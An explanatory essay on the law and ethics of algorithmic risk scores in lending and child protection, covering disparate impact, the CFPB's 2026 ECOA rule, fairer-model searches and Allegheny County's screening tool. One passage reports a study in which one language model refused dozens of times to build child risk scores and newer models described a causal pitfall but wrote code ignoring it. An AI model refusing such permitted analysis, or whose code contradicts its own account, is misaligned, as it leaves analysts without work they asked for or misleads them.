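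The third step used to be mostly hypothetical, because nobody could rerun a thousand decisions with a different loan officer. Now a developer can train many versions of a model and compare their results before anyone sues. A rejected applicant usually has to get far enough in court to see the lender's model and data before making the same comparison.

The words "as well" also leave room for argument, because the commentary gave no figure for how close the performance must be. If the alternative raised the default rate from 4.0% to 4.1%, the plaintiff would call that equal performance and the lender might not.

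### Searching for a fairer model

A search for a less discriminatory model can succeed because models that predict about equally well may treat groups quite differently. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) tried a simple version of this search on mortgage applications from 2021 HMDA data. Four of the five researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group that is now suing the CFPB over its new rule.

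Most searches adjust the settings of one kind of model. Samad and colleagues suggest comparing different kinds first, which a small lender can afford to do. They tested logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest (a vote among many trees), naive Bayes (which treats each input as separate evidence) and nearest neighbors (which predicts the majority outcome of the five most similar past applications).

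Each model learned to predict whether lenders had denied an application. The researchers then imagined a lender with $1 billion that approves the safest-looking applications until the money runs out. For each model, they compared the share of Black applicants denied with the expected value of the loans.

No model did best on both. The random forest without race produced the most valuable loans but denied more Black applicants than the alternatives, while naive Bayes with race as an input denied the fewest. The usual fairness measures didn't settle the choice either:

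| Gap between Black and white applicants, in percentage points | False positive rate | Share of positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10 | 18 |
| Nearest neighbors | 4 | 19 |
| Decision tree | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 43 | 3 |

A lender that wanted equal false positive rates would choose nearest neighbors and avoid the random forest. A lender that wanted its predictions to be equally reliable for both groups would do the reverse. This is the conflict that Chouldechova's formula describes. (Another of the study's measures looks miscalculated. By its stated definition, the "equal odds" gap for the random forest should be the average of 24 and 43 points, or 33.5, but the table gives 24.)

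The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to which model to pick. Public HMDA data don't show who repaid, so Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved loan was repaid and every denied applicant would have defaulted. Under that assumption, the most accurate model is the one that best reproduces past lenders' decisions, including any unfair ones. In court, a lender would want to compare models by how well they predict actual defaults.

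The measure of loan value also plays down the importance of accuracy. The researchers start from the formula

$$EV = P \times R - (1-P) \times L$$

where $P$ is the chance of repayment, $R$ the amount repaid and $L$ the loss on a default. They use the model's accuracy as $P$ and then drop the second term. Take two models with accuracies of 67% (about what the random forest achieved) and 63% (an invented figure), and ignore interest. On $1 billion of loans, the shortened formula gives $670 million and $630 million, a difference of 6%. With losses included, the values are $340 million and $260 million, and the less accurate model looks 24% worse.

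Searches within one kind of model can also find improvements. Samad and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which a change to the training method cut racial disparities in loan approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without reducing accuracy. The ACLU auditors did something similar in Allegheny County by retraining the model without the variables they objected to.

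### Can a lender use race to choose its model?

In Samad and colleagues' study, models given applicants' race often denied fewer Black applicants. A lender generally couldn't use them, because considering race in a credit decision is disparate treatment, which both fair lending laws forbid. Adding race to a model can also lower Black applicants' approval rate, as it did in Coots and colleagues' audit of personal loans, where the models predicted actual defaults.

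Lenders usually get around the ban by keeping race out of the model and using it only to compare the results of candidate models. The lender then applies the same formula to every applicant. Critics answer that a lender still makes a decision because of race if it rejects a model because of the race of the people the model would turn down. Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar argument in a 2009 employment case, and the CFPB quotes him in its rule.

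Some opponents of the rule replied that borrowers, unlike college applicants, don't compete for a fixed number of places. That is mostly true of a large lender that can raise more money. But when a lender changes its model, some people who would have been approved can still be denied. In the invented example above, the white approval rate fell by one point. The lender in Samad and colleagues' simulation also had a fixed budget.

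The CFPB used to encourage these searches, saying in its 2024 fair lending report that robust testing of credit models should include looking for less discriminatory algorithms and adopting them. Two years later, lenders asked the agency to confirm that they could still check the demographic effects of their policies. It declined to add that assurance to the rule, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws that still require such checks.

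### Wells Fargo and Navy Federal

Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Wells Fargo had approved 47% of Black homeowners who completed a mortgage refinancing application in 2020, compared with 72% of white homeowners. Across all lenders, the figures were 71% and 87%. Borrowers sued in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that the bank's scoring and underwriting software put minority applicants in riskier categories by relying on factors that stand in for race. Wells Fargo says it treated all applicants alike and that legitimate credit-related factors explain the difference.

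In August 2025 Judge James Donato refused to let the borrowers sue as a class. The ruling didn't decide whether the bank discriminated, but it may make suing over software impractical for a single borrower. Paying experts to obtain the model, rebuild its decisions and test alternatives can easily cost more than one borrower lost by being refused a cheaper loan.

The Navy Federal case began with a CNN analysis in December 2023. CNN found that in 2022 the credit union, which serves military families, approved more than 75% of white applicants and fewer than half of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans, the widest gap among the 50 largest mortgage lenders. Black applicants were more than twice as likely to be denied as white applicants even when they matched on more than a dozen other variables. Navy Federal objected that CNN had no data on credit scores, cash deposits or applicants'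 history with the lender.

Borrowers sued in federal court in Virginia, alleging that the credit union's partly automated underwriting caused the gap. In May 2024 Judge Leonie Brinkema dismissed their claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claim proceed. She also struck the class allegations, and the borrowers appealed that ruling. At this stage a judge considers only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if proven, so she did not decide whether the software was unfair.

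Both defenses resemble the mortgage industry's reply to The Markup, and they have some merit. Bhutta and colleagues found that recorded risk factors explain most of the national gap in denials. But national averages can't rule out discrimination by a particular lender, and the unexplained gap was larger at stricter lenders. A lender's own files could show how much of its gap remains after accounting for credit scores and savings. Even if these factors explained the entire gap, that would address only the first two steps of the test, because a factor that predicts default can still have a less discriminatory substitute.

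### The CFPB's rule of April 22, 2026

The CFPB published its final rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. Under the rule, ECOA doesn't allow disparate impact claims. The rule followed an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

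A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it intending to help or hurt a group. The change matters for machine learning because a model can pick up information about race from other inputs without anyone intending it. The CFPB also deleted a comment under which neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be open to challenge because of their effects.

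Its main argument is about wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as motives and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which describes a consequence. ECOA only forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other traits.

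The section of the Fair Housing Act on home loans also lacks the language about consequences, which is a problem for the CFPB. It forbids discrimination "because of" race, much as ECOA does, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the Court gave little explanation and that a nearby exemption supports reading the section this way. That exemption lets property appraisers consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law banned only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions instead excuse conduct that would otherwise be intentional discrimination, such as using age in a sound credit scoring system.

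For almost 50 years, regulators had relied on a Senate committee report from 1976, the year Congress extended ECOA to race. The report said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it named the Supreme Court's leading disparate impact case on employment as a guide. The CFPB replies that a committee report can't add to a law what its text leaves out.

It also gives practical reasons. It thinks the threat of liability pushes lenders to consider race when they design policies, which may be unconstitutional, and discourages new methods that could widen access to credit, including AI models. Opponents pointed out that the proposal gave no examples of lenders considering race for this reason.

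The rule also narrows Regulation B's ban on discouraging people from applying because of a protected trait. The ban now covers only spoken or written words and images, whereas the commentary used to mention "acts or practices". *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the old version had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they opened branches or advertised. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders use to reach groups that have trouble getting credit. For-profit lenders can no longer use certain traits to decide who qualifies, so they have fewer ways to correct accidental exclusion, and the rule puts less pressure on them to look for it.

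### The case against the rule

Opponents read the same text differently, arguing that Congress took the phrase "on the basis of" from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision that created disparate impact liability in employment. They also note that ECOA requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB says this wording could refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. Congress also considered bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, but passed neither.

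Lower courts have mostly favored the opponents' position, though with little analysis. Two federal appeals courts found that ECOA allows disparate impact claims, but the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two others assumed that it does without deciding the question. The Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

Opponents object on practical grounds that intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. A developer who feeds hundreds of variables into a model may have no view about any of them, so there is no motive to find. The CFPB acknowledges this argument but says that policy can't override the law, which it reads as Congress's choice not to prohibit unintended effects.

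Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, both nonprofits, filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026 with BLDS, which does statistical analysis for clients such as banks, and SolasAI, a software developer (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). Both companies may lose business if lenders stop testing for disparate impact. The plaintiffs didn't ask for an order suspending the rule while the case continues, and Judge Beryl Howell's schedule for written arguments runs into January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

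The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. It challenges all three parts of the rule.

The CFPB can't count on judges to defer to its reading of ECOA, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. The CFPB has a reasonable argument from the text, but the Supreme Court's treatment of similar wording in the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, is a serious obstacle. The CFPB itself accepts that courts have the last word on whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims, so a borrower could still bring one and ask a judge to reject the agency's reading.

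### What still applies to mortgages

The rule affects mortgages less than other loans because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the CFPB can't change that law or the Supreme Court's reading of it. The Wells Fargo and Navy Federal plaintiffs sued under both statutes, so their cases could continue even if the ECOA claims failed. No equivalent federal law covers car loans, credit cards or personal loans like those Coots and colleagues audited. Before the rule, ECOA was the main federal law that might have required a lender to fix a personal-loan model that unintentionally overestimated women's risk.

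Federal enforcement has weakened for mortgages too. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed deleting its own disparate impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act. If those regulations were deleted, borrowers could still sue, but they would have to rely on court decisions for the details of the legal test.

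Some states have moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule under its own discrimination law, which covers lending, housing and employment. The Mortgage Bankers Association has challenged the rule in court. One commenter told the CFPB that, because state law and the Fair Housing Act remain in force, banks were unlikely to change their compliance programs much. A national mortgage lender probably has good reason to keep searching for fairer models, but a company that makes only personal loans in states without such laws has much less reason to.

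### The laws that reach child protection agencies

Families under investigation aren't applying for credit or housing, so neither fair lending law helps them. The main federal law on race that applies to their cases is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, including state and county child protection agencies. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also applies to these agencies because they are part of government.

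The Equal Protection Clause and Title VI both require proof of intentional discrimination when a family sues. The Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs can't use Title VI to challenge disparate impact. A Black family flagged by Allegheny County's tool would therefore have to show that the county adopted the score, or one of its inputs, because it would burden Black families. Evidence that the county knew about the unequal effects and used the tool anyway would not normally be enough.

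Federal agencies could go further than private plaintiffs because their regulations required funding recipients to avoid unjustified disparate impact. The 2016 guidance that Baron and colleagues cite was based on this authority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact provisions in its own Title VI regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services, the main federal funder of child protection, has its own regulations, which the repeal didn't change. But the April 2025 executive order applies to the whole executive branch, so an agency whose risk score has racially uneven results has little reason to expect a federal challenge on that ground.

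Correcting a disparity may carry more legal risk than leaving it in place. Oregon's fairness correction set different cutoffs for different racial groups, which is explicit racial classification. Courts let government agencies classify people by race only in narrow circumstances, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based college admissions narrowed them further. An agency in 2026 would probably be legally safer using Oregon's uncorrected score.

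Disability law gives parents more grounds to sue. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers recipients of federal money, and Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local governments. It is disputed whether either law allows disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court assumed in 1985 that Section 504 covers at least some disparate impact. The CFPB argues that *Sandoval* casts doubt on this assumption because Congress modeled Section 504 on Title VI, and it cites a split among appeals courts. The Sixth Circuit held in 2019 that Section 504 doesn't allow such claims, while the Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that Title II does.

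A disabled parent may not need to rely on disparate impact. Developers of child protection scores mostly leave out race, but some versions of Allegheny's tool use diagnoses of particular disorders as inputs. A parent could argue that this uses disability directly, while a Black parent would struggle to find similar evidence in a model that excludes race. The Department of Health and Human Services' 2024 regulations under Section 504 also forbid child welfare decisions based on generalizations that a parent can't safely care for a child because of a disability.

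An agency could reply that the score only helps decide whether to investigate, and that an investigator then assesses the parent individually. It could add that a diagnosis is one of many inputs and may improve predictions. The complaint about Allegheny's tool reached the Justice Department in 2022 and raised this kind of issue, but it has produced no public ruling on whether a statistical weight counts as a forbidden generalization.

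## What fairness requires when the state acts on a predicted risk

Discrimination law leaves child protection agencies largely free to use risk scores, apart from the open question about disability. An agency can therefore obey the law and still treat families unfairly. Much of the argument over these tools is about what fair treatment requires, and better data would settle only part of that argument.

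### The case for the most accurate score

Allegheny County commissioned an ethical review of its tool. In that review, *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) argued that hotline workers will decide which families to investigate whether or not they have a score, so the county should compare the score with the workers' unaided judgment, not with perfection. A more accurate method sends fewer investigators to safe homes and misses fewer children in danger, so they thought that not using the most accurate one would itself raise ethical problems.

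Their approval required the county to train its staff, keep monitoring the tool, provide help that works, and not treat the score as a reason to cut spending. The county agreed in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) and said that the score should never override a worker's judgment. Deborah Schilling Wolfe of the University of Pennsylvania still worried about moving too far from that judgment. She told The Chronicle of Social Change that good casework builds trust, which can make parents more willing to accept help.

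Dare and Gambrill also assumed that predictive models make fewer mistakes than even very good professionals. But in a later study of Allegheny, Stapleton and colleagues corrected their data and then could not tell whether the workers or the score alone had been more accurate.

The reviewers took racial bias in the records seriously. They compared the tool with predictive policing, where officers search young Black men more often, find more offenses, and so create records that seem to justify more searches. They thought the hotline's use of scores was different, because a high score leads to a home visit that can show whether the family is dangerous.

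This defense depends on investigators correcting the hotline's mistakes. In Michigan, Baron and colleagues found that investigators made the racial gap larger. Among children whose calls had passed screening, investigators placed Black children in foster care at a rate 1.7 percentage points (50%) higher than for white children with the same risk. But the gap was small among children who were safe at home, so a wrongly flagged Black family was not much more likely than a wrongly flagged white family to lose a child. This partly supports Dare and Gambrill, although both families would still have been investigated.

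Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, challenge the idea that more accuracy is always fairer. They describe a score as

$$Y = \rho Z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $Z$ is a family's true risk, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\rho$ measures how closely the score follows the risk. If two groups' average risks differ by $\Delta$ and the agency selects only families above a high threshold $t$, the ratio of the groups' selection rates grows roughly as $\exp(t\rho\Delta)$. Greater accuracy and greater scarcity both widen the relative gap.

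For example, suppose an agency has room for 5% of all families, and the families fall into two equally large groups whose average risks are half a standard deviation apart. A weak score ($\rho$ = 0.4) selects about 6% of the riskier group and 4% of the other. A better score ($\rho$ = 0.8) selects about 7% and 3%.

Moon and colleagues saw a similar pattern among 583 families at a Toronto agency when they added noise to a risk score. This is unsurprising, because noise makes any ranking more random. The pattern is a weak reason to prefer a less accurate score, since in their model the more accurate one selects more families who really are at high risk. The reason is stronger if the gap comes partly from biased records, because a model that predicts those records more accurately will then reproduce more of the bias.

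### What should the score predict?

Allegheny's tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Its defenders can reasonably argue that removal is the strongest sign of danger in an agency's records. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe removal as often a last resort, which a court orders when there are imminent and unresolved concerns about a child's safety. By then an investigator and a judge have examined the family, whereas anyone can make a referral, including an angry former partner. Children with high scores in Allegheny also had more hospital visits for injuries.

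Critics reply that a removal still records what officials did. Officials in Michigan removed Black children in danger almost twice as often as white children in danger, so a model that perfectly predicted removals there would give the Black children almost twice the average score. An agency could close this gap by lowering the Black children's scores, but it would then overlook more Black children in danger. Raising the white children's scores would make more sense if investigation and foster care protect children than if they mostly do harm.

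Choosing which outcome a model predicts is partly a moral decision, because it determines whose past judgments the agency will repeat. The Latin American developers said they chose their outcome because it was easy to predict, but ease of prediction does not show whose judgments the agency should repeat.

Past decisions can distort other targets too. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, Zhang and Coston (2026) consider hotline staff who want to know how likely a child is to have a new referral if they dismiss a call. The records don't show this for families they investigated, because the investigation or the services that followed may have changed the outcome. Estimates from Allegheny data suggest that 30% of children would have a new referral if staff dismissed every call, and 20% if they investigated every call.

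A model that ignores this effect can give low scores to the children whom an investigation helps most. Suppose that for one kind of call the chance of a new referral is 40% after a dismissal but only 10% after an investigation, and that screeners investigate nine out of ten such calls. The recorded rate is

$$0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 13\%$$

For a second kind of call, the chance is 20% whatever the hotline does. A model trained on all the records would rank the second kind as riskier, although dismissing a call of the first kind is twice as dangerous.

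One solution is to train the model only on dismissed calls. This works if dismissed and investigated calls with the same recorded information were equally risky to dismiss. That is doubtful at a hotline, where a screener may investigate because of something the caller said that isn't in the data.

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models account for the effect of screening on later outcomes when asked to write code for a risk score. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic synthetic hotline records and varied how much guidance the request contained. Without guidance, none of the 169 usable answers from the six older models estimated the risk after a dismissal. The five newer models, tested in September 2026, did so in 34 of 150 answers, 24 of them from Claude Opus 5.5. When the request explained in ordinary language how screening might affect later outcomes, the newer models almost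 always estimated this risk, and the older ones did so about half the time.

In 57% of the newer models' unguided answers about child welfare, the text mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code did not account for this. Most of these answers included a warning about the limitation. A careful analyst would notice the warning, but people may defer to the software. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favor.

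GPT-5.6 Sol refused 43 times to build a score for individual children, and GPT-5 refused once, both citing concerns about ranking children and families. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to analyze groups instead, for example by comparing rates of new referrals after investigations and dismissals. None of the newer models refused. Whether a model refuses doesn't establish whether scoring children is acceptable, and an agency that left that decision to its software would get a different result depending on the model it used. Zhang and Coston advise analysts to take such objections seriously but not to rely on a model to raise them.

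### Risk or benefit?

Even a perfect estimate of danger doesn't tell an agency which families it can help. Suppose it has one place in an intensive support program and two families who could use it:

| Chance of serious harm to a child | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the program | 50% | 30% |
| With the program | 45% | 10% |
| Reduction | 5 points | 20 points |

A risk score puts family A first. Yet if the agency faced this choice 100 times, it would prevent serious harm to about 5 children by always choosing family A and to about 20 by always choosing family B. If $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ stand for harm without and with the program, and $X$ for what the agency knows about the family, the two rankings use

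$$\underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid X]}_{\text{risk}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{E[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X]}_{\text{benefit}}$$

Ranking families by risk gives the same order as ranking them by how much a program would help if the program prevents the same share of harm in every family, but the two orders can differ sharply if it doesn't. Liu and colleagues describe an American program that gave people on unemployment benefits a score from 1 to 20 based on how long they would probably stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to use employment and training services. The score predicted the length of stay well, but it was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

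There are still good reasons to put risk first. Many people think the worst-off have the strongest claim to help, even when the same money would achieve more elsewhere. Family A may also benefit little only because the program is poorly suited to its problems, and ranking by benefit would then punish the family for the agency's failure. And benefit is much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same family both with and without help.

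These reasons apply best to help that a family can refuse. The worst-off have a claim to receive something good, which does not justify giving them a burden. Liu and colleagues make a related point about Cook County, Illinois, where officials used risk scores to recommend supervised release for people awaiting trial. Supervision can mean electronic monitoring, which may make things worse by catching people in minor breaches of its rules. Liu and colleagues argue that officials who think riskier people deserve more scrutiny should defend that view on moral grounds instead of assuming that the extra scrutiny is efficient.

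A child protection investigation is harder to classify because it burdens parents but may protect a child who cannot ask for help. It also gives the agency information it needs to know what would help. Still, an agency that compels families to accept investigations should have evidence that the investigations prevent harm.

Dare and Gambrill raised this problem in their review, asking what good it would do to diagnose more asthma without an effective treatment. They drew on a World Health Organization principle that screening for a condition requires a treatment for it. They thought child protection met this standard, based on a 2013 report Dare wrote for the New Zealand government. Allegheny County replied that its immediate concern was finding the right children to investigate, since only then could it identify who needed services. That is a coherent reason to start with risk, but it does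 not establish whether the services work.

### Poverty, surveillance and race

If Black children face more danger on average, an accurate score will flag them more often even if nobody discriminates. Some researchers think this difference in danger explains most of the racial gap in child protection. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a finding by Drake and colleagues that racial differences in confirmed abuse largely match those in infant mortality, low birth weight and premature birth. Caseworkers' prejudice cannot directly cause a premature birth, so the match suggests that the same hardships contribute to all of these differences. Rittenhouse and colleagues also report recent evidence that poverty causes maltreatment. In several studies, the racial gaps in referrals and foster care shrank or reversed once researchers accounted for income.

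Other researchers put more weight on who observes families and how those observers react. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies suggesting that doctors are more likely to report possible abuse when a child is Black and more likely to overlook it when a child is white. On this view, part of what looks like higher risk reflects closer observation by doctors and by the public agencies that keep records on poor families.

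The Michigan study is the best evidence that discrimination matters after a call comes in, because it compares children with the same risk of future maltreatment. In that comparison, the gap between Black and white children at the screening step was 5 percentage points. When Baron and colleagues used an ordinary adjustment for recorded traits instead, the gap was 3.7 points. The ordinary adjustment understated the unequal treatment, which is a reason for caution about studies that adjust for income.

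Investigators in Michigan were also less likely to remove children of their own race from dangerous homes, and the great majority of investigators were white. This helps explain why so much of the disparity concerned children in danger. Baron and colleagues think leniency toward white parents may have harmed their children, because earlier research in Michigan found that at-risk children of both races did better in foster care. They estimate that lowering Black children's removal rate to the white rate could widen the racial gap in adult criminal convictions by 10%. A later paper, *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), also found higher placement rates for Black children at equal risk in national data.

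The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because poverty may explain much of why Black children are referred more often, while discrimination explains some of what officials do with those referrals. Baron and colleagues' analysis begins after a call is made, so they cannot say how much of the difference in referrals is justified. Dare and Gambrill had suggested that racial gaps might be unobjectionable if they reflected greater need, perhaps because of poverty, but noted in a footnote that the tool's designers seemed to have shown that poverty alone did not explain the gaps in referrals and placements.

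Even if poverty explained the whole gap, not every response to it would be fair. A parent who leaves a child alone because she can't afford childcare may need money more than an investigator. A score can correctly identify this family as high-risk and still lead the agency to do the wrong thing, because high risk doesn't mean an investigation would help.

A score usually can't satisfy every measure of fairness, and the people affected don't agree on what to equalize. In interviews for *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, 12 parents and social workers slightly preferred equalizing error rates across groups to leaving out traits such as race or flagging each group equally often. When they compared individual cases, they mostly disagreed about which families the score should treat alike. Twelve people are too few to represent parents or social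 workers generally, but their disagreement shows that consultation may not produce a single answer.

### Reasons and appeals

A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why. CDIA, a trade group for credit reporting companies, quotes the official commentary on Regulation B, under which the lender must give the actual reasons even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders still had to give specific reasons when a complex algorithm made them hard to identify. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not tick a reason on a sample form if that reason did not accurately describe the decision.

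The CFPB withdrew the first circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, and its website now marks the second as archived. The duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025) explains that the withdrawn documents never had the force of law. The agency's 2026 rule did not remove the duty either, judging by the list of changes in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

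It is less clear whether the agency has issued new guidance. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that a Circular 2026-03, dated May 5, 2026, restates that lenders must explain decisions made by complex algorithms. The circular's number and subject closely resemble those of the withdrawn 2022 circular, so the article may be describing that one by mistake.

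Reasons are useful because they let people correct mistakes. An applicant who learns that an unpaid debt led to the refusal can pay it, or show that it belongs to someone else. Reasons are much less useful against discrimination, because a letter to one applicant doesn't show how the lender treated similar applicants of another race.

A family with a high score may never learn that the score exists. Allegheny County limited access to trained workers with a direct need for the score, following Dare and Gambrill, who recommended this to protect families from stigma. The restriction also prevents families from checking the score, so when Allegheny's software returned zeros for parts of some families' histories, those families could not notice the error. New York does not tell even the caseworker which cases its model has flagged.

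Dare and Gambrill discussed consent but not notice or appeal. They acknowledged that people who need the county's services may have no real choice about giving it their data. They thought a hotline call provided some justification for using the data anyway, especially if a diligent screener could already have looked up the same records. The county went further and concluded that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, because it already owned the data and workers could already see them. But looking up a parent's drug treatment is different from combining hundreds of records into a prediction, and having access to each record doesn't by itself justify the new use.

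Once a county has linked data, they can also be used for other purposes. Veale (2019) examined "function creep", the spread of a system to new purposes, both inside and outside the county, in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*, written for a later Allegheny project on families with babies. Dare and Gambrill's argument about consent would not cover a model that scores every newborn, because no call has raised a concern about the family. They said that scoring children at birth would be harder to justify.

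An agency has a serious argument for keeping a score secret at first, because telling parents before a visit could give an abuser time to hide evidence or frighten a child into silence. This doesn't justify permanent secrecy, since the agency could disclose the score and the main records behind it once the investigation ends, except where this would endanger someone. The agency also can't justify permanent secrecy on the grounds that the score only prompts an investigation and that parents can defend themselves in court if it later seeks removal. Most investigations never lead to a removal hearing, and the hearing concerns the child's safety, not whether the score was correct.

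Appeals would still correct mistakes in only one direction. Parents can appeal a score that is too high, but if a score is too low and the hotline dismisses the call as a result, a young child has nobody to appeal for them. An agency has to look for those mistakes itself, for example by having experienced staff review a random sample of dismissed calls.
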